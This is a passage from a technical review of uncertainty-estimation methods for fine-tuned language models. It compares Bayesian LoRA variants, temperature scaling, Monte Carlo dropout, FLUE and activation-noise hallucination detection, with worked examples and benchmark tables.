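BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, learns the spread during fine-tuning instead. Wang and colleagues give every entry of A a mean and a standard deviation, and leave B without noise:

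W = W₀ + B(A_mean + A_sd · ε)

Each training step draws new Gaussian random numbers ε, makes predictions with the noisy weights, and adjusts B, the means and the standard deviations to reduce

−ln p(data | W) + β × KL(learned distribution ‖ prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the learned distribution is from the prior, a standard Gaussian, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. Noise usually makes the fit worse, so training could reduce it to almost nothing without this penalty. The penalty preserves noise where it does little harm to the fit. BLoB stores a standard deviation for every entry of A, which gives it about 40 per cent more trainable parameters than plain LoRA.

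### TFB: adding noise to a finished adapter

Owners of existing adapters may not want to train them again. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), by Shi and colleagues, turns a trained adapter into a distribution over weights without retraining it, using a single noise level, σ, for the whole model.

The method first rewrites the adapter without changing its effect. A singular value decomposition splits B into

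B = U diag(d) Vᵀ

and TFB then defines a new pair of matrices:

B′ = U diag(d),  A′ = VᵀA

Their product B′A′ equals BA. TFB adds Gaussian noise to A′, with standard deviation σ/dᵢ in row i. When B′ multiplies that row by dᵢ, the two factors cancel, and the complete weight matrix becomes

W = W₀ + BA + σUε

where ε contains independent random numbers with standard deviation 1. TokUR's noise has the same form. The difference is that TokUR takes its directions from the original matrix W₀, and TFB takes them from B, so its noise falls in the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output.

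A rank-2 example shows the cancellation. Let B have rows (1.2, 1.6), (−0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0), and let A have rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The decomposition gives d = (2, 0.5). One random draw with σ = 0.01 gives the following.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | (0.300, 0.400) | (−0.400, 0.300) |
| Stretch dᵢ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noise on A′, σ/dᵢ | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Random draw ε | (1, −1) | (0.5, 2) |
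| A′ with noise | (0.305, 0.395) | (−0.390, 0.340) |
| Update BA | (0.600, 0.800) | (−0.200, 0.150) |
| Update with noise | (0.610, 0.790) | (−0.195, 0.170) |

The noise on A′ is four times as large in row 2 as in row 1, but the entries of the final update vary by 0.01 in both rows. The update's third row stays at zero because the adapter never used that direction.

Equal noise of 0.01 on every entry of A would instead have given standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.005 in the two rows of the update. The noise in the update would also have depended on how training happened to divide the scale between B and A. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged but would double that noise. TFB's noise is the same for every pair of matrices with the same product.

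TFB chooses σ by searching for the largest value that barely changes the model's performance on an "anchor" dataset. In the main experiments, this dataset was 500 training questions without their labels. The unperturbed model's own answers served as the labels, and the log-loss could change by at most 0.3 per cent, for example from 0.2000 to 0.2006.

The search is a bisection between 0.001 and 0.015. Suppose the largest acceptable value is 0.0047. The midpoint, 0.008, changes the loss too much, so it becomes the new upper limit. The next midpoint, 0.0045, is acceptable and becomes the lower limit. The next three midpoints, 0.00625, 0.0054 and 0.0049, are all too large, so the search returns 0.0045 after five rounds. For ordinary adapters on six tasks, the search gave average values between 0.0038 and 0.0045.

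The labels are the model's own answers, so the procedure does not test whether they are correct. The search measures how much noise can be added before it changes the model's confidence in its answers to familiar questions.

### What the equivalence theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues prove that this search can give the same result as generalised variational inference, which chooses σ to minimise

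log-loss + λ × KL(noise distribution ‖ prior)

The theorem assumes that the log-loss, averaged over the noise and the data distribution, is a convex function of σ from zero up to some limit. It also assumes a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, with a standard deviation σₚ above that limit. The proof restricts this prior to the same r directions as the noise because the KL divergence would otherwise be infinite.

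Under these assumptions, each noisy entry contributes

½ (σ²/σₚ² − 1 − ln(σ²/σₚ²))

to the KL divergence. This falls as σ rises towards σₚ, and halving a small σ adds about 0.69 nats per entry. Among all the noise levels that keep the log-loss below a given ceiling, the largest one therefore has the smallest KL divergence. It follows that for every λ there is some ceiling at which the two procedures choose the same σ.

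The theorem does not identify that ceiling. Ordinary variational inference sets λ to one divided by the number of training examples, and nothing links this value to a tolerance of 0.3 per cent. For Llama-2-7B, TFB used a tolerance of 0.5 or 1 per cent, depending on how overfitted the adapter was. The prior is also unusual, because the training data have already determined its centre. The proof concerns log-loss on correct labels, while the main experiments used the model's own answers. TFB is a sensible way to set the noise, but the theorem doesn't show that the result is close to the true posterior.

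### How the four compare on the same model

Shi and colleagues tested all four approaches on Llama-3.1-8B after five passes through the training data. The table gives results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on college chemistry questions, for which the adapters were trained on OpenBookQA, another science set. Accuracy and calibration error are percentages, and lower calibration error and log-loss are better.

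| Method | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | Chemistry calibration error | Chemistry log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 81.1 | 16.4 | 1.20 | 32.5 | 1.91 |
| Ensemble of three | 82.6 | 13.5 | 0.80 | 18.9 | 1.40 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.18 | 14.5 | 1.27 |
| BLoB | 82.3 | 5.4 | 0.51 | 16.7 | 1.34 |
| TFB on the plain adapter | 82.5 | 11.6 | 0.85 | 14.6 | 1.39 |

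The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, because the test set had only 299 questions. BLoB had the lowest log-loss of the four on five of the six tasks where training and test questions came from the same source. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA each had the lowest calibration error on three tasks. TFB improved on the plain adapter's calibration and log-loss on all six, but by less than BLoB did. Its log-loss was about the same as the ensemble's.

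Keeping BLoB's learned means but discarding its standard deviations raised the calibration error on ARC-Challenge from 5.4 to 12.4 per cent. Adding TFB's single noise level to those means lowered the error to 6.5 per cent, with a log-loss of 0.53 compared with BLoB's 0.51. So one noise level recovered most of what BLoB gained from a separate standard deviation for every entry of A. Even without noise, BLoB's means were better calibrated than the plain adapter, and they tolerated more noise in TFB's search. Part of BLoB's advantage therefore seems to come from training under noise, which makes the weights less sensitive to it.

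The shape of the noise also made little difference. With BLoB's means, log-loss on ARC-Challenge was between 0.51 and 0.53 whether the noise covered the whole weight matrix, had equal size on every entry of A, or followed TFB's σ/dᵢ rule.

TFB improved calibration more than log-loss when one adapter learned all six tasks together. The calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7 to 1.1 per cent, but log-loss fell only from 0.35 to 0.34, and accuracy fell from 86.7 to 86.5 per cent. Restricting the noise to the last layer also gave a calibration error of 1.1 per cent with ten draws, and took far less time because the earlier layers had to run only once.

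### Questions unlike the training set

The ranking of the methods changed little under mild distribution shifts. Plain adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, had a calibration error of 10.8 per cent. The error was 7.2 per cent for an ensemble, 7.8 for Laplace-LoRA, 5.7 for TFB and 2.5 for BLoB. Accuracy was between 85.5 and 87.2 per cent for all of them.

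College chemistry was much harder, and the plain adapter answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly. The ensemble, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and TFB all greatly reduced its overconfidence. But giving each of the four options a probability of 25 per cent would produce a log-loss of 1.39, the same as TFB's and almost the same as the ensemble's. Only Laplace-LoRA and BLoB did better, and only slightly. The methods therefore improved on the plain adapter mostly by making weak predictions less confident.

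TFB's calibration error on chemistry also depended on whether its anchor questions came from the training set or the test set. With test-set anchors, the error was 29.7 per cent, close to the plain adapter's 32.5. On college physics, it was 36.2 per cent with test-set anchors, 19.7 with training-set anchors and 38.4 for the plain adapter. On OpenBookQA itself, the two kinds of anchor gave nearly the same error, 7.4 and 7.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues call the effect of the anchors' source negligible, which is fair for most of their results but not for those on chemistry and physics.

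They also illustrate TFB with a small network trained on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4. The predictions of the noisy copies spread further apart outside that range, where a good measure of missing knowledge should be higher. But noise in the first layer's weights has a larger effect when x is far from zero, wherever the training points are. Because these points were centred on zero, the example does not show whether the spread grows with distance from the data or with the size of the input.

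### Newer designs

ScalaBL, by Samplawski and colleagues, reduces the number of uncertain quantities. It places a vector s of r numbers between the two adapter matrices and puts the distribution on s alone:

W = W₀ + B diag(s_mean + s_sd · ε) A

The update BA is a sum of r matrices, each the product of a column of B and a row of A. In ScalaBL, these matrices are fixed once training ends, and the noise changes only how much each one is scaled. With r = 8, two sampled copies of the model differ only in eight scaling factors for each adapted weight matrix.

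ScalaBL is trained like BLoB but adds far fewer parameters. For each adapted matrix, BLoB adds r × n standard deviations, which is 28,672 when n = 3,584 and r = 8, while ScalaBL adds 2r = 16 parameters. Across a 7-billion-parameter model, ScalaBL adds about 1,000 parameters and BLoB adds millions. The number ScalaBL adds per matrix does not grow with the width of the model. ScalaBL has been applied to a model with 32 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier Bayesian LoRA work had about 7 billion.

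Three other recent designs each change a different part of the method. BaLoRA makes the noise depend on the input, so the amount can differ between questions. DALorRA masks ranks at random, which removes some of the r patterns from the update in each copy. Bayesian-LoRA derives the distribution over most weights from a small set of values called inducing weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* includes ScalaBL but none of these three, so its results don't show how they would rank.

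### Do the usual tests leave anything to learn?

Most of these methods are tested on a shared set of questions that dates back to the work on Laplace-LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues argue in their benchmark that these questions are a poor test because current models can already answer most of them. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. When the adapter has so little to learn, a distribution over adapters is mainly a compute-intensive way to correct the model's confidence.

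Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to do that. It uses the temperature that minimises the log-loss on a separate set of labelled questions. It needs no noise or copies, and it never changes the answer. The benchmark compares it with the Bayesian methods on Qwen3-8B. The physics columns again give results for adapters trained on OpenBookQA. Each Winogrande question involves choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence.

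| Method | ARC-Challenge calibration error | Log-loss | Winogrande (640 examples) calibration error | Log-loss | Physics calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 7.9 | 0.83 | 22.7 | 2.61 | 31.0 | 1.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 0.28 | 12.6 | 0.58 | 16.9 | 0.97 |
| Ensemble of ten | 6.5 | 0.64 | 19.8 | 1.80 | 28.2 | 1.47 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 0.85 | 18.9 | 0.61 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
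| BLoB | 3.0 | 0.26 | 10.8 | 0.61 | 22.3 | 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 0.26 | 12.5 | 0.65 | 21.9 | 1.04 |
| TFB | 6.5 | 0.58 | 19.9 | 1.87 | 23.8 | 1.29 |

Temperature scaling roughly matches BLoB and ScalaBL on familiar questions and clearly beats TFB and the ensemble. It also holds up well under distribution shift, although it was fitted to other data. It had the lowest log-loss of all the methods on four of five college subjects, all but biology.

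Temperature scaling has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses labelled questions that the other methods do not. For Winogrande, the validation set holds 30,164 sentences, 47 times as many as the 640 in the small training set. Fitting the temperature, a single number, should need only a fraction of them, but someone with just 640 labelled sentences would have to hold some back from training.

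BLoB also has a small advantage that changing the temperature could not provide. On the small Winogrande set, its Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, was 0.341, compared with 0.366 for temperature scaling. When there are two options, changing the temperature does not change how questions rank by confidence. Neither the benchmark nor the TFB experiments include AUROC, which would have measured that ranking directly.

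### Model size and training time

BLoB's lead over temperature scaling shrinks as models grow. These are the benchmark's log-losses on ARC-Challenge for five sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | Plain adapter | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.96 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| 4 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
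| 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

At 14 billion parameters, temperature scaling outperforms both. The plain adapter's calibration error fell steadily as model size increased, from 36 to 6 per cent. Larger models might still benefit on tasks that are as hard for them as ARC-Challenge is for a small model, but these results give no reason to expect a gain on questions they already answer well.

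TFB does much worse here than in Shi and colleagues' own tests, possibly because the adapters were trained for longer. Samplawski and colleagues trained every adapter for 5,000 steps of four examples each, which is about 18 passes through ARC-Challenge and 31 through the small Winogrande set. Shi and colleagues used five passes. An adapter that has nearly memorised its training questions has a very low loss on them, and Samplawski and colleagues used those same questions as TFB's anchor. The tolerance was 0.3 per cent of that loss, which allows very little noise, so an overconfident adapter stays overconfident. Shi and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters, but Samplawski and colleagues kept the default.

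The same training schedule complicates one of the main conclusions Samplawski and colleagues draw from the benchmark, that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data are scarce. With 160 or 640 Winogrande examples, BLoB and ScalaBL had much better log-loss than the plain adapter. With 10,234 examples, the plain adapter reached 0.36, the same as BLoB and better than ScalaBL's 0.39. But the number of steps was fixed, so training made 125 passes through the smallest set and only two through the largest. Stopping earlier on the small sets might have removed part of the problem that the Bayesian methods solved.

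### Tasks with more to learn

The benchmark also includes tasks that the original model does badly, so that fine-tuning has more room to improve it. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters that can read images must choose the equation that produced a plotted curve. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised its accuracy from 67 to 97 per cent. The plain adapter was already well calibrated, with a calibration error of 1.6 per cent and a log-loss of 0.09. No Bayesian method noticeably reduced that loss, and ScalaBL raised it to 0.14. So even when a model has much to learn, these methods may not be useful if there are plenty of training examples.

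They helped more on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, where fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples taught the model almost nothing. The plain adapter had an accuracy of 51 per cent and a log-loss of 4.76, compared with 58 per cent and 1.07 for ScalaBL, 57 per cent and 1.22 for BLoB, and 50 per cent and 3.18 for TFB. Temperature scaling matched the best methods on log-loss, at 1.14, but did not change the accuracy.

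The Bayesian methods had a clearer lead over temperature scaling when the test questions looked different from the training questions. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to evaluate logical formulas and was then tested on the same kind of problem drawn as a circuit. Accuracy fell from about 85 to about 62 per cent for most methods. On the circuits, temperature scaling had a calibration error of 12.3 per cent, about the same as the plain adapter. BLoB's was 7.9 per cent and TFB's was 3.3 per cent, although TFB had been the worst calibrated method on the original formulas. A correction fitted to familiar questions can therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, although temperature scaling did not fail on the college subjects.

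The team also added increasing amounts of noise to medical images. When the images were barely readable, the plain adapter was still confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA all became much less confident. Temperature scaling again did about as well as these four methods.

### Costs, and a different ranking

The benchmark also criticises earlier papers for reporting little about the time and memory the methods need. Drawing ten adapters means running the model ten times for each question, and Laplace-LoRA's memory use grows steeply with model size. Preparing the distribution also takes time. On BoolQ, the largest of the six training sets, TFB's search took Shi and colleagues 1,452 seconds, compared with 7,251 for training with BLoB. But TFB needs a finished adapter, which took 6,489 seconds to train, so it saves time only when an adapter has already been trained.

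A distribution over weights can be used for active learning as well as calibration. In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next, and a good measure of what it doesn't know should pick the examples it would learn most from. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on matching equations to curves. They trained an adapter on ten labelled examples, scored 1,000 unlabelled ones, labelled the ten with the highest scores, and trained again from scratch. The Bayesian methods ranked examples by epistemic uncertainty, measured as the disagreement between copies of the model, while the plain adapter and temperature scaling ranked them by the entropy of a single prediction.

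All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with a lower log-loss than the methods that used one prediction, but their order changed. ScalaBL came first, and ensembles and TFB also did well. BLoB had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on calibration but was no better on log-loss. The same people designed ScalaBL and built this benchmark, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

However, the Bayesian methods in this experiment both select training examples differently and average several predictions at test time. With so few training examples, averaging alone could lower the log-loss. Training a plain adapter on the examples that ScalaBL selected would separate the two effects.

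## Does dropout at inference still work for large language models?

Dropout also turns one finished model into many, and it is older than the noise methods described so far. Engineers introduced it to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets every output of a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and scales up the remaining outputs so that their average stays the same:

h̃ⱼ = zⱼhⱼ / (1 − p), where zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

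With p = 0.5, the outputs (2, −1, 3, 0.5) might become (4, 0, 6, 1). The random pattern of zeros, called a mask, changes at every training step, so the network learns not to depend on any single output. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times with different masks, averages the predictions and uses their spread to estimate uncertainty.

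Zeroing an output has the same effect as zeroing one column of the next weight matrix, so each dropout mask is equivalent to a different set of weights. This is how dropout connects to the posterior over weights.

### Why training with dropout matters

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that ordinary dropout training minimises, up to a constant factor, the log-loss under random weights plus a KL divergence from a prior. BLoB's objective has the same form. The loss at each training step, computed with one random mask, estimates the first term. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, takes the place of the second. Training thus moves the masked copies of the network towards the posterior of a Bayesian model, a deep Gaussian process, as closely as masks at the chosen dropout rate allow.

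The argument applies only to networks trained with dropout, because that training adjusts the weights so that the masked copies fit the data. In a network trained without dropout, most masked copies may fit the data too badly to count as samples from a posterior.

The original experiments used small networks. In one, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far outside the range of the data, the network with dropout off predicted an implausible value with high confidence. With dropout on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the predictions varied widely between runs. This variation kept growing with distance from the data in a network with ReLU units but levelled off in one with tanh units. Ten runs were enough for a reasonable estimate.

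### Large models have mostly stopped using it

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, but the LLaMA developers reported none. Developers now usually train on the pretraining text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting. Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained BERT-base and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at several dropout rates. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering.

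They also found that one of two editing methods changed facts more easily in BERT models pretrained without dropout. They suggest that this is because dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a model trained without dropout has fewer copies, and a mask could remove a fact that the model had learned well. Disagreement between masked versions of the model would then depend both on how well the model learned a fact and on how it stores that fact.

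A dropout mask is also a large disturbance. At dropout rate p, it typically changes a vector of outputs by √(p/(1 − p)) times the vector's length. This factor is 0.10 at a rate of 1 per cent, 0.33 at 10 per cent and 1.22 at 60 per cent. The change to each output is proportional to its size, so losing one very large output can matter more than losing hundreds of small ones.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) tried dropout at inference on Llama models, which have no dropout layers. Dropping 1 per cent of the outputs of the upper feed-forward blocks cut accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent. When a little random noise was added to the activations instead, accuracy was 70.8 per cent. The drop from dropout is about 32 of 1,221 questions, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't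 test whether copies of the model with different outputs dropped disagreed more on wrong answers.

The score can still be useful if dropout lowers accuracy, because the intact model could write the answer and the masked copies could be used only to score it, as in TokUR. But if the model was trained without dropout, the dropout rate is just another noise setting, which someone has to choose by testing values on labelled answers.

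A model can adapt to dropout masks if it is trained further with them. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) did this with COCONUT, a model that reasons in hidden states before it writes an answer. COCONUT's reasoning is the same on every attempt at a problem, so reinforcement learning has no variation to learn from. Jung gave each attempt its own mask and kept it fixed through all the reasoning steps, so each attempt used one consistent set of weights. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.3 to 29.0 per cent.

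### Nineteen small models with dropout switched on

The broadest test of dropout at inference covers 19 transformers with about 4 to 355 million parameters, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. These are far smaller than current language models, and several come from families whose pretraining used dropout, so the results are weak evidence about large models trained without dropout.

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false items and tested it on 200 others. Half the items, labelled "memory", came from SQuAD, and the model judged whether an answer to a question about a short passage was correct. The other half, labelled "reasoning", came from HellaSwag, and the model judged whether a sentence correctly continued a scene. The researchers varied dropout separately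 in the attention and feed-forward parts and ran every item 100 times. The table shows average accuracy across the models, in per cent.

| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | SQuAD items | HellaSwag items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3 | 49.7 |

At a dropout rate of 0.1, which is usual in training, performance fell only slightly on average, but ten of the 19 models did worse than with dropout off. A RoBERTa model already specialised for SQuAD fell from 73.5 to 49.7 per cent, which is no better than guessing. At 0.6, dropout in either part removed most of the models' ability on the SQuAD items, and the feed-forward part was slightly more sensitive.

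The data do not support Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that dropout harms memory and largely spares reasoning. Accuracy on the HellaSwag items was about 50 per cent before any dropout, which is what guessing would give, so dropout could not be expected to lower it. The answers were also unstable. The five most accurate models had standard deviations between runs of 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points, and tossing a coin on 100 true-or-false items would give 5. The "memory" label is also doubtful, since the SQuAD items came with a passage and the wrong answers belonged to other questions. A model could reject many of those answers without recalling any fact.

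The standard deviation of whole-test accuracy between runs ranged from zero for GPT-Neo to 3.4 points for RoBERTa-base, close to the 3.5 points expected from coin tosses on 200 items. Neither figure shows whether the variation is a useful uncertainty score. A model that always answered "true" would have no variation, and accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change between right and wrong. The study did not measure whether answers that changed between runs were more often wrong, which they would need to be for the changes to indicate uncertainty.

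It also scored each run separately, while Monte Carlo dropout averages the runs' predictions before choosing an answer. The table therefore shows the losses of single masked copies of the model, and the averaged prediction might have done better.

### FLUE: sampling layers in a single run

Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, tried to get the effect of dropout from one run instead of many by using the hidden states of several layers as if they came from several models. Their sampling procedure, MC-FLUE, has four steps:

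1. Find a block of neighbouring upper layers whose hidden states point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
2. For each coordinate of the hidden state, draw random positive weights that sum to one, with one weight per layer. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how equal they are.
3. Mix the layers with these weights, and repeat to get several sampled vectors.
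4. Pass the samples through the model's output layer and compute an entropy for the token.

Suppose three layers have the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 at one coordinate. Mixing them with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 1.02, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90. If all three layers had the value 1.0, every mixture would be 1.0, so the spread of the samples measures how much the upper layers differ from one another. The full FLUE method adds a small trained network that turns the sequence of token scores into one score for the answer.

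The theory behind the method is a bound on entropy. With both sides averaged over the posterior, it is

H[ token | weights ] ≲ H[ hidden state | weights ] + δ

A bound of this kind holds for discrete quantities because uncertainty about the token cannot exceed uncertainty about the hidden state plus the uncertainty about the token that remains once the hidden state is known. Gao and colleagues assume that this remaining uncertainty, δ, is very small in the upper layers. But a hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, not the token itself. If those probabilities are split evenly between two tokens, δ is 0.69 nats, which is all the uncertainty about the token. The assumption therefore holds only where the model is confident.

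Hidden states are also continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its scale. Halving all 4,096 values in a hidden state would lower its entropy by about 2,839 nats without removing any information. And the left side of the bound is aleatoric uncertainty, but the method uses the result as an estimate of total uncertainty.

The claimed link to dropout is even weaker. Gao and colleagues prove it in the limit where the layers become identical and α grows without bound. In that limit all the weights become equal, so every mixture is the same and the samples have no spread, whereas dropout at any fixed rate produces one. The result can show at most that the two methods have similar averages, but the uncertainty estimate depends on the differences between samples. In practice the layers are also far from identical, given the similarity threshold of 0.75.

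FLUE's scores could still be useful for other reasons. The tests covered eight open-weight models, seven with 7 to 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The table gives the average AUROC on five question sets. The length-normalised score is token entropy averaged over the answer.

| Questions | FLUE | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
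| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.775 | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| SQuAD (passages) | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.770 | 0.869 | 0.611 | 0.578 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.807 | 0.867 | 0.611 | 0.679 |

FLUE leads on three of the five datasets, but semantic entropy leads on the other two by wider margins, so its average is slightly higher, at 0.802 against 0.792. FLUE is faster, taking 15 minutes on a sample of SQuAD questions with Llama 2 7B, compared with 76 minutes for semantic entropy with ten generated answers.

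The results also vary greatly between similar models. FLUE's average AUROC was 0.836 on Llama 3 8B but 0.635 on Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy beat it on every dataset. Using more layers or more samples did not reliably help.

It is hard to tell how much the layer mixing contributes, because FLUE, unlike the three baselines, has a trained network for combining token scores. Giving the same network ordinary token entropies would separate the two effects. The main experiments include neither this comparison nor one with real Monte Carlo dropout, which FLUE is supposed to approximate.

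*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, criticises FLUE for giving an answer one score with no indication of how reliable that score is. Its method still mixes layers but uses the same weights for all coordinates, so each sample lies between hidden states that the model produced. A trained network then estimates both the answer's uncertainty and the precision of that estimate, but training it requires reference answers. The method starts from a token score that measures total uncertainty, although the paper calls the result epistemic.

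### Dropout in a separate checker

Some papers on language models apply Monte Carlo dropout to a small classifier that judges the language model's answers, rather than to the language model itself. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base on 21,000 examples to decide whether a response was faithful to a source text. Averaging 20 runs with dropout raised its accuracy on 4,500 test responses from 91.3 to 93.2 per cent. AUROC barely changed, from 0.977 to 0.978, so the classifier ranked responses about as well as before. A different cut-off on the single-run scores might have given much of the same accuracy gain.

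Caiado and Hahsler had tested the same DeBERTa model, which lost ten percentage points with dropout on. They trained it on far fewer examples and did not average the runs, and either difference could help explain the contrast.

The spread between a classifier's runs measures how unsure the classifier is of its verdict. A language model may give the same false statement every time while the classifier confidently marks it as false, in which case both uncertainties are low. The classifier's spread may also be high for a response that the language model would give every time, because the source text is hard to interpret.

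Such a classifier can also fail outside its training domain. With dropout off, Chundru and Biswas' checker had an AUROC of only 0.515 on biomedical claims. A good measure of missing knowledge should have risen sharply on those claims, but they did not report how much the checker's predictions varied there with dropout on.

### When dropout is a reasonable choice

Monte Carlo dropout suits networks trained with dropout at the same rate and in the same layers as at inference. Small classifiers built on BERT or DeBERTa often meet this condition and can feasibly be run 20 times. Averaging the runs may improve their predictions. A LoRA adapter trained with dropout also meets the condition, but applying dropout to it, like the other adapter methods, leaves the frozen weights unchanged.

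The Bayesian argument for dropout does not apply to a large model pretrained without it, and in the one direct test on such a model, a dropout rate of only 1 per cent reduced accuracy. Additive noise also lacks that justification, but it does not erase whole outputs, and its strength is easier to adjust in small steps. FLUE avoids the repeated runs, but the evidence supports it only as a trained score based on differences between layers, and it needs testing on each new model before use.

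## What does random noise in the hidden activations add to ordinary sampling?

Adding a small random number to each activation is a gentler change than dropout. Liu and colleagues use this noise to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. Their method changes the model slightly before each answer, in addition to varying the choice of tokens as ordinary sampling does.

### Ten answers from ten noisy models

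The procedure needs no training:

1. Draw a noise vector ε whose entries are uniform random numbers between 0 and α, the perturbation strength.
2. Add ε to the feed-forward activations of the upper layers, using the same vector in each of those layers and at every token.
3. Let the noisy model write one answer at temperature 0.5.
4. Repeat with a new vector each time until there are ten answers.
5. Compute the entropy of the ten final answers.

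The last step treats each answer's share of the samples as its probability. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Two of three sampled solutions give a total of 3 bolts, and the third gives 4:

H = −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.64 nats

The paper gives 0.275 for this example, using base-10 logarithms and rounded fractions. Solutions that reach 3 in different words count as the same answer, so the score ignores how the model reached the answer. With ten answers and natural logarithms, the score ranges from 0, when all agree, to 2.30, when all differ.

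Here the noisy models generate the answers, whereas TokUR generates them with the unaltered model. Noise that changes one token early in a solution can change the rest of it. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that noise improved the models' accuracy.

### Why this amounts to changing weights

A feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the activations a, and multiplies those by a second matrix W₂. With noise it computes

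W₂(a + ε) = W₂a + W₂ε

Because ε stays the same for the whole answer, the last term is a constant added to the layer's output. It therefore acts as a bias, which is an ordinary weight, so each noise vector defines a slightly different model that generates the whole answer. Adding this constant only approximates changing a bias inside the nonlinear function, because that bias's effect on the output varies from token to token.

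Averaged over noise vectors, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = ∫ Πₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, ω) q(ω) dω

where ω stands for the weights and q for their distribution under the noise. This is the fixed-copy average that TokUR gave up in favour of fresh noise at every token. Calling q a posterior would be generous. The training data do not determine α, and Llama's feed-forward blocks have no trained biases, so in those models the noise adds weights that training never set.

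All the upper layers share one noise vector because each layer adds its update to the same hidden state, where independent disturbances would partly cancel. Twelve independent disturbances of equal size typically add up to about 3.5 times the size of one, compared with 12 times if they all point the same way. Sharing the vector reduces the cancelling but doesn't eliminate it, because each layer's own matrix turns the vector in a different direction.

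The bias form also lets a graphics processor generate ten answers in one batch, because they all use the same weight matrices and the processor only has to add a different noise vector, a few thousand numbers long, to each answer's activations. Using ten noisy versions of a matrix would break up the batch.

Oddly, the noise is never negative. Each entry has an average of α/2 and a standard deviation of only 0.29α, so two independent noise vectors point largely the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Most of the disturbance is common to all ten copies, and this shared part moves them away from the trained model together but does not by itself make them disagree. Numbers drawn between −α/2 and α/2 would have the same spread without the common shift.

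### Why not just raise the temperature?

A higher temperature would also make the answers more varied, but its effect depends only on the logits. Suppose that in two different problems the right token leads its only rival by 2 logits. The rival then has the same probability in both problems at any given temperature, such as 0.018 at temperature 0.5. Suppose also that noise leaves the lead at 2 in the first problem, but in the second changes it to 0 in half the noisy runs and 4 in the other half. At temperature 0.5, the rival's average probability in the second problem rises to 0.25. If this one token decides the answer, the probability that ten samples all agree is 0.83 in the first problem and 0.06 in the second.

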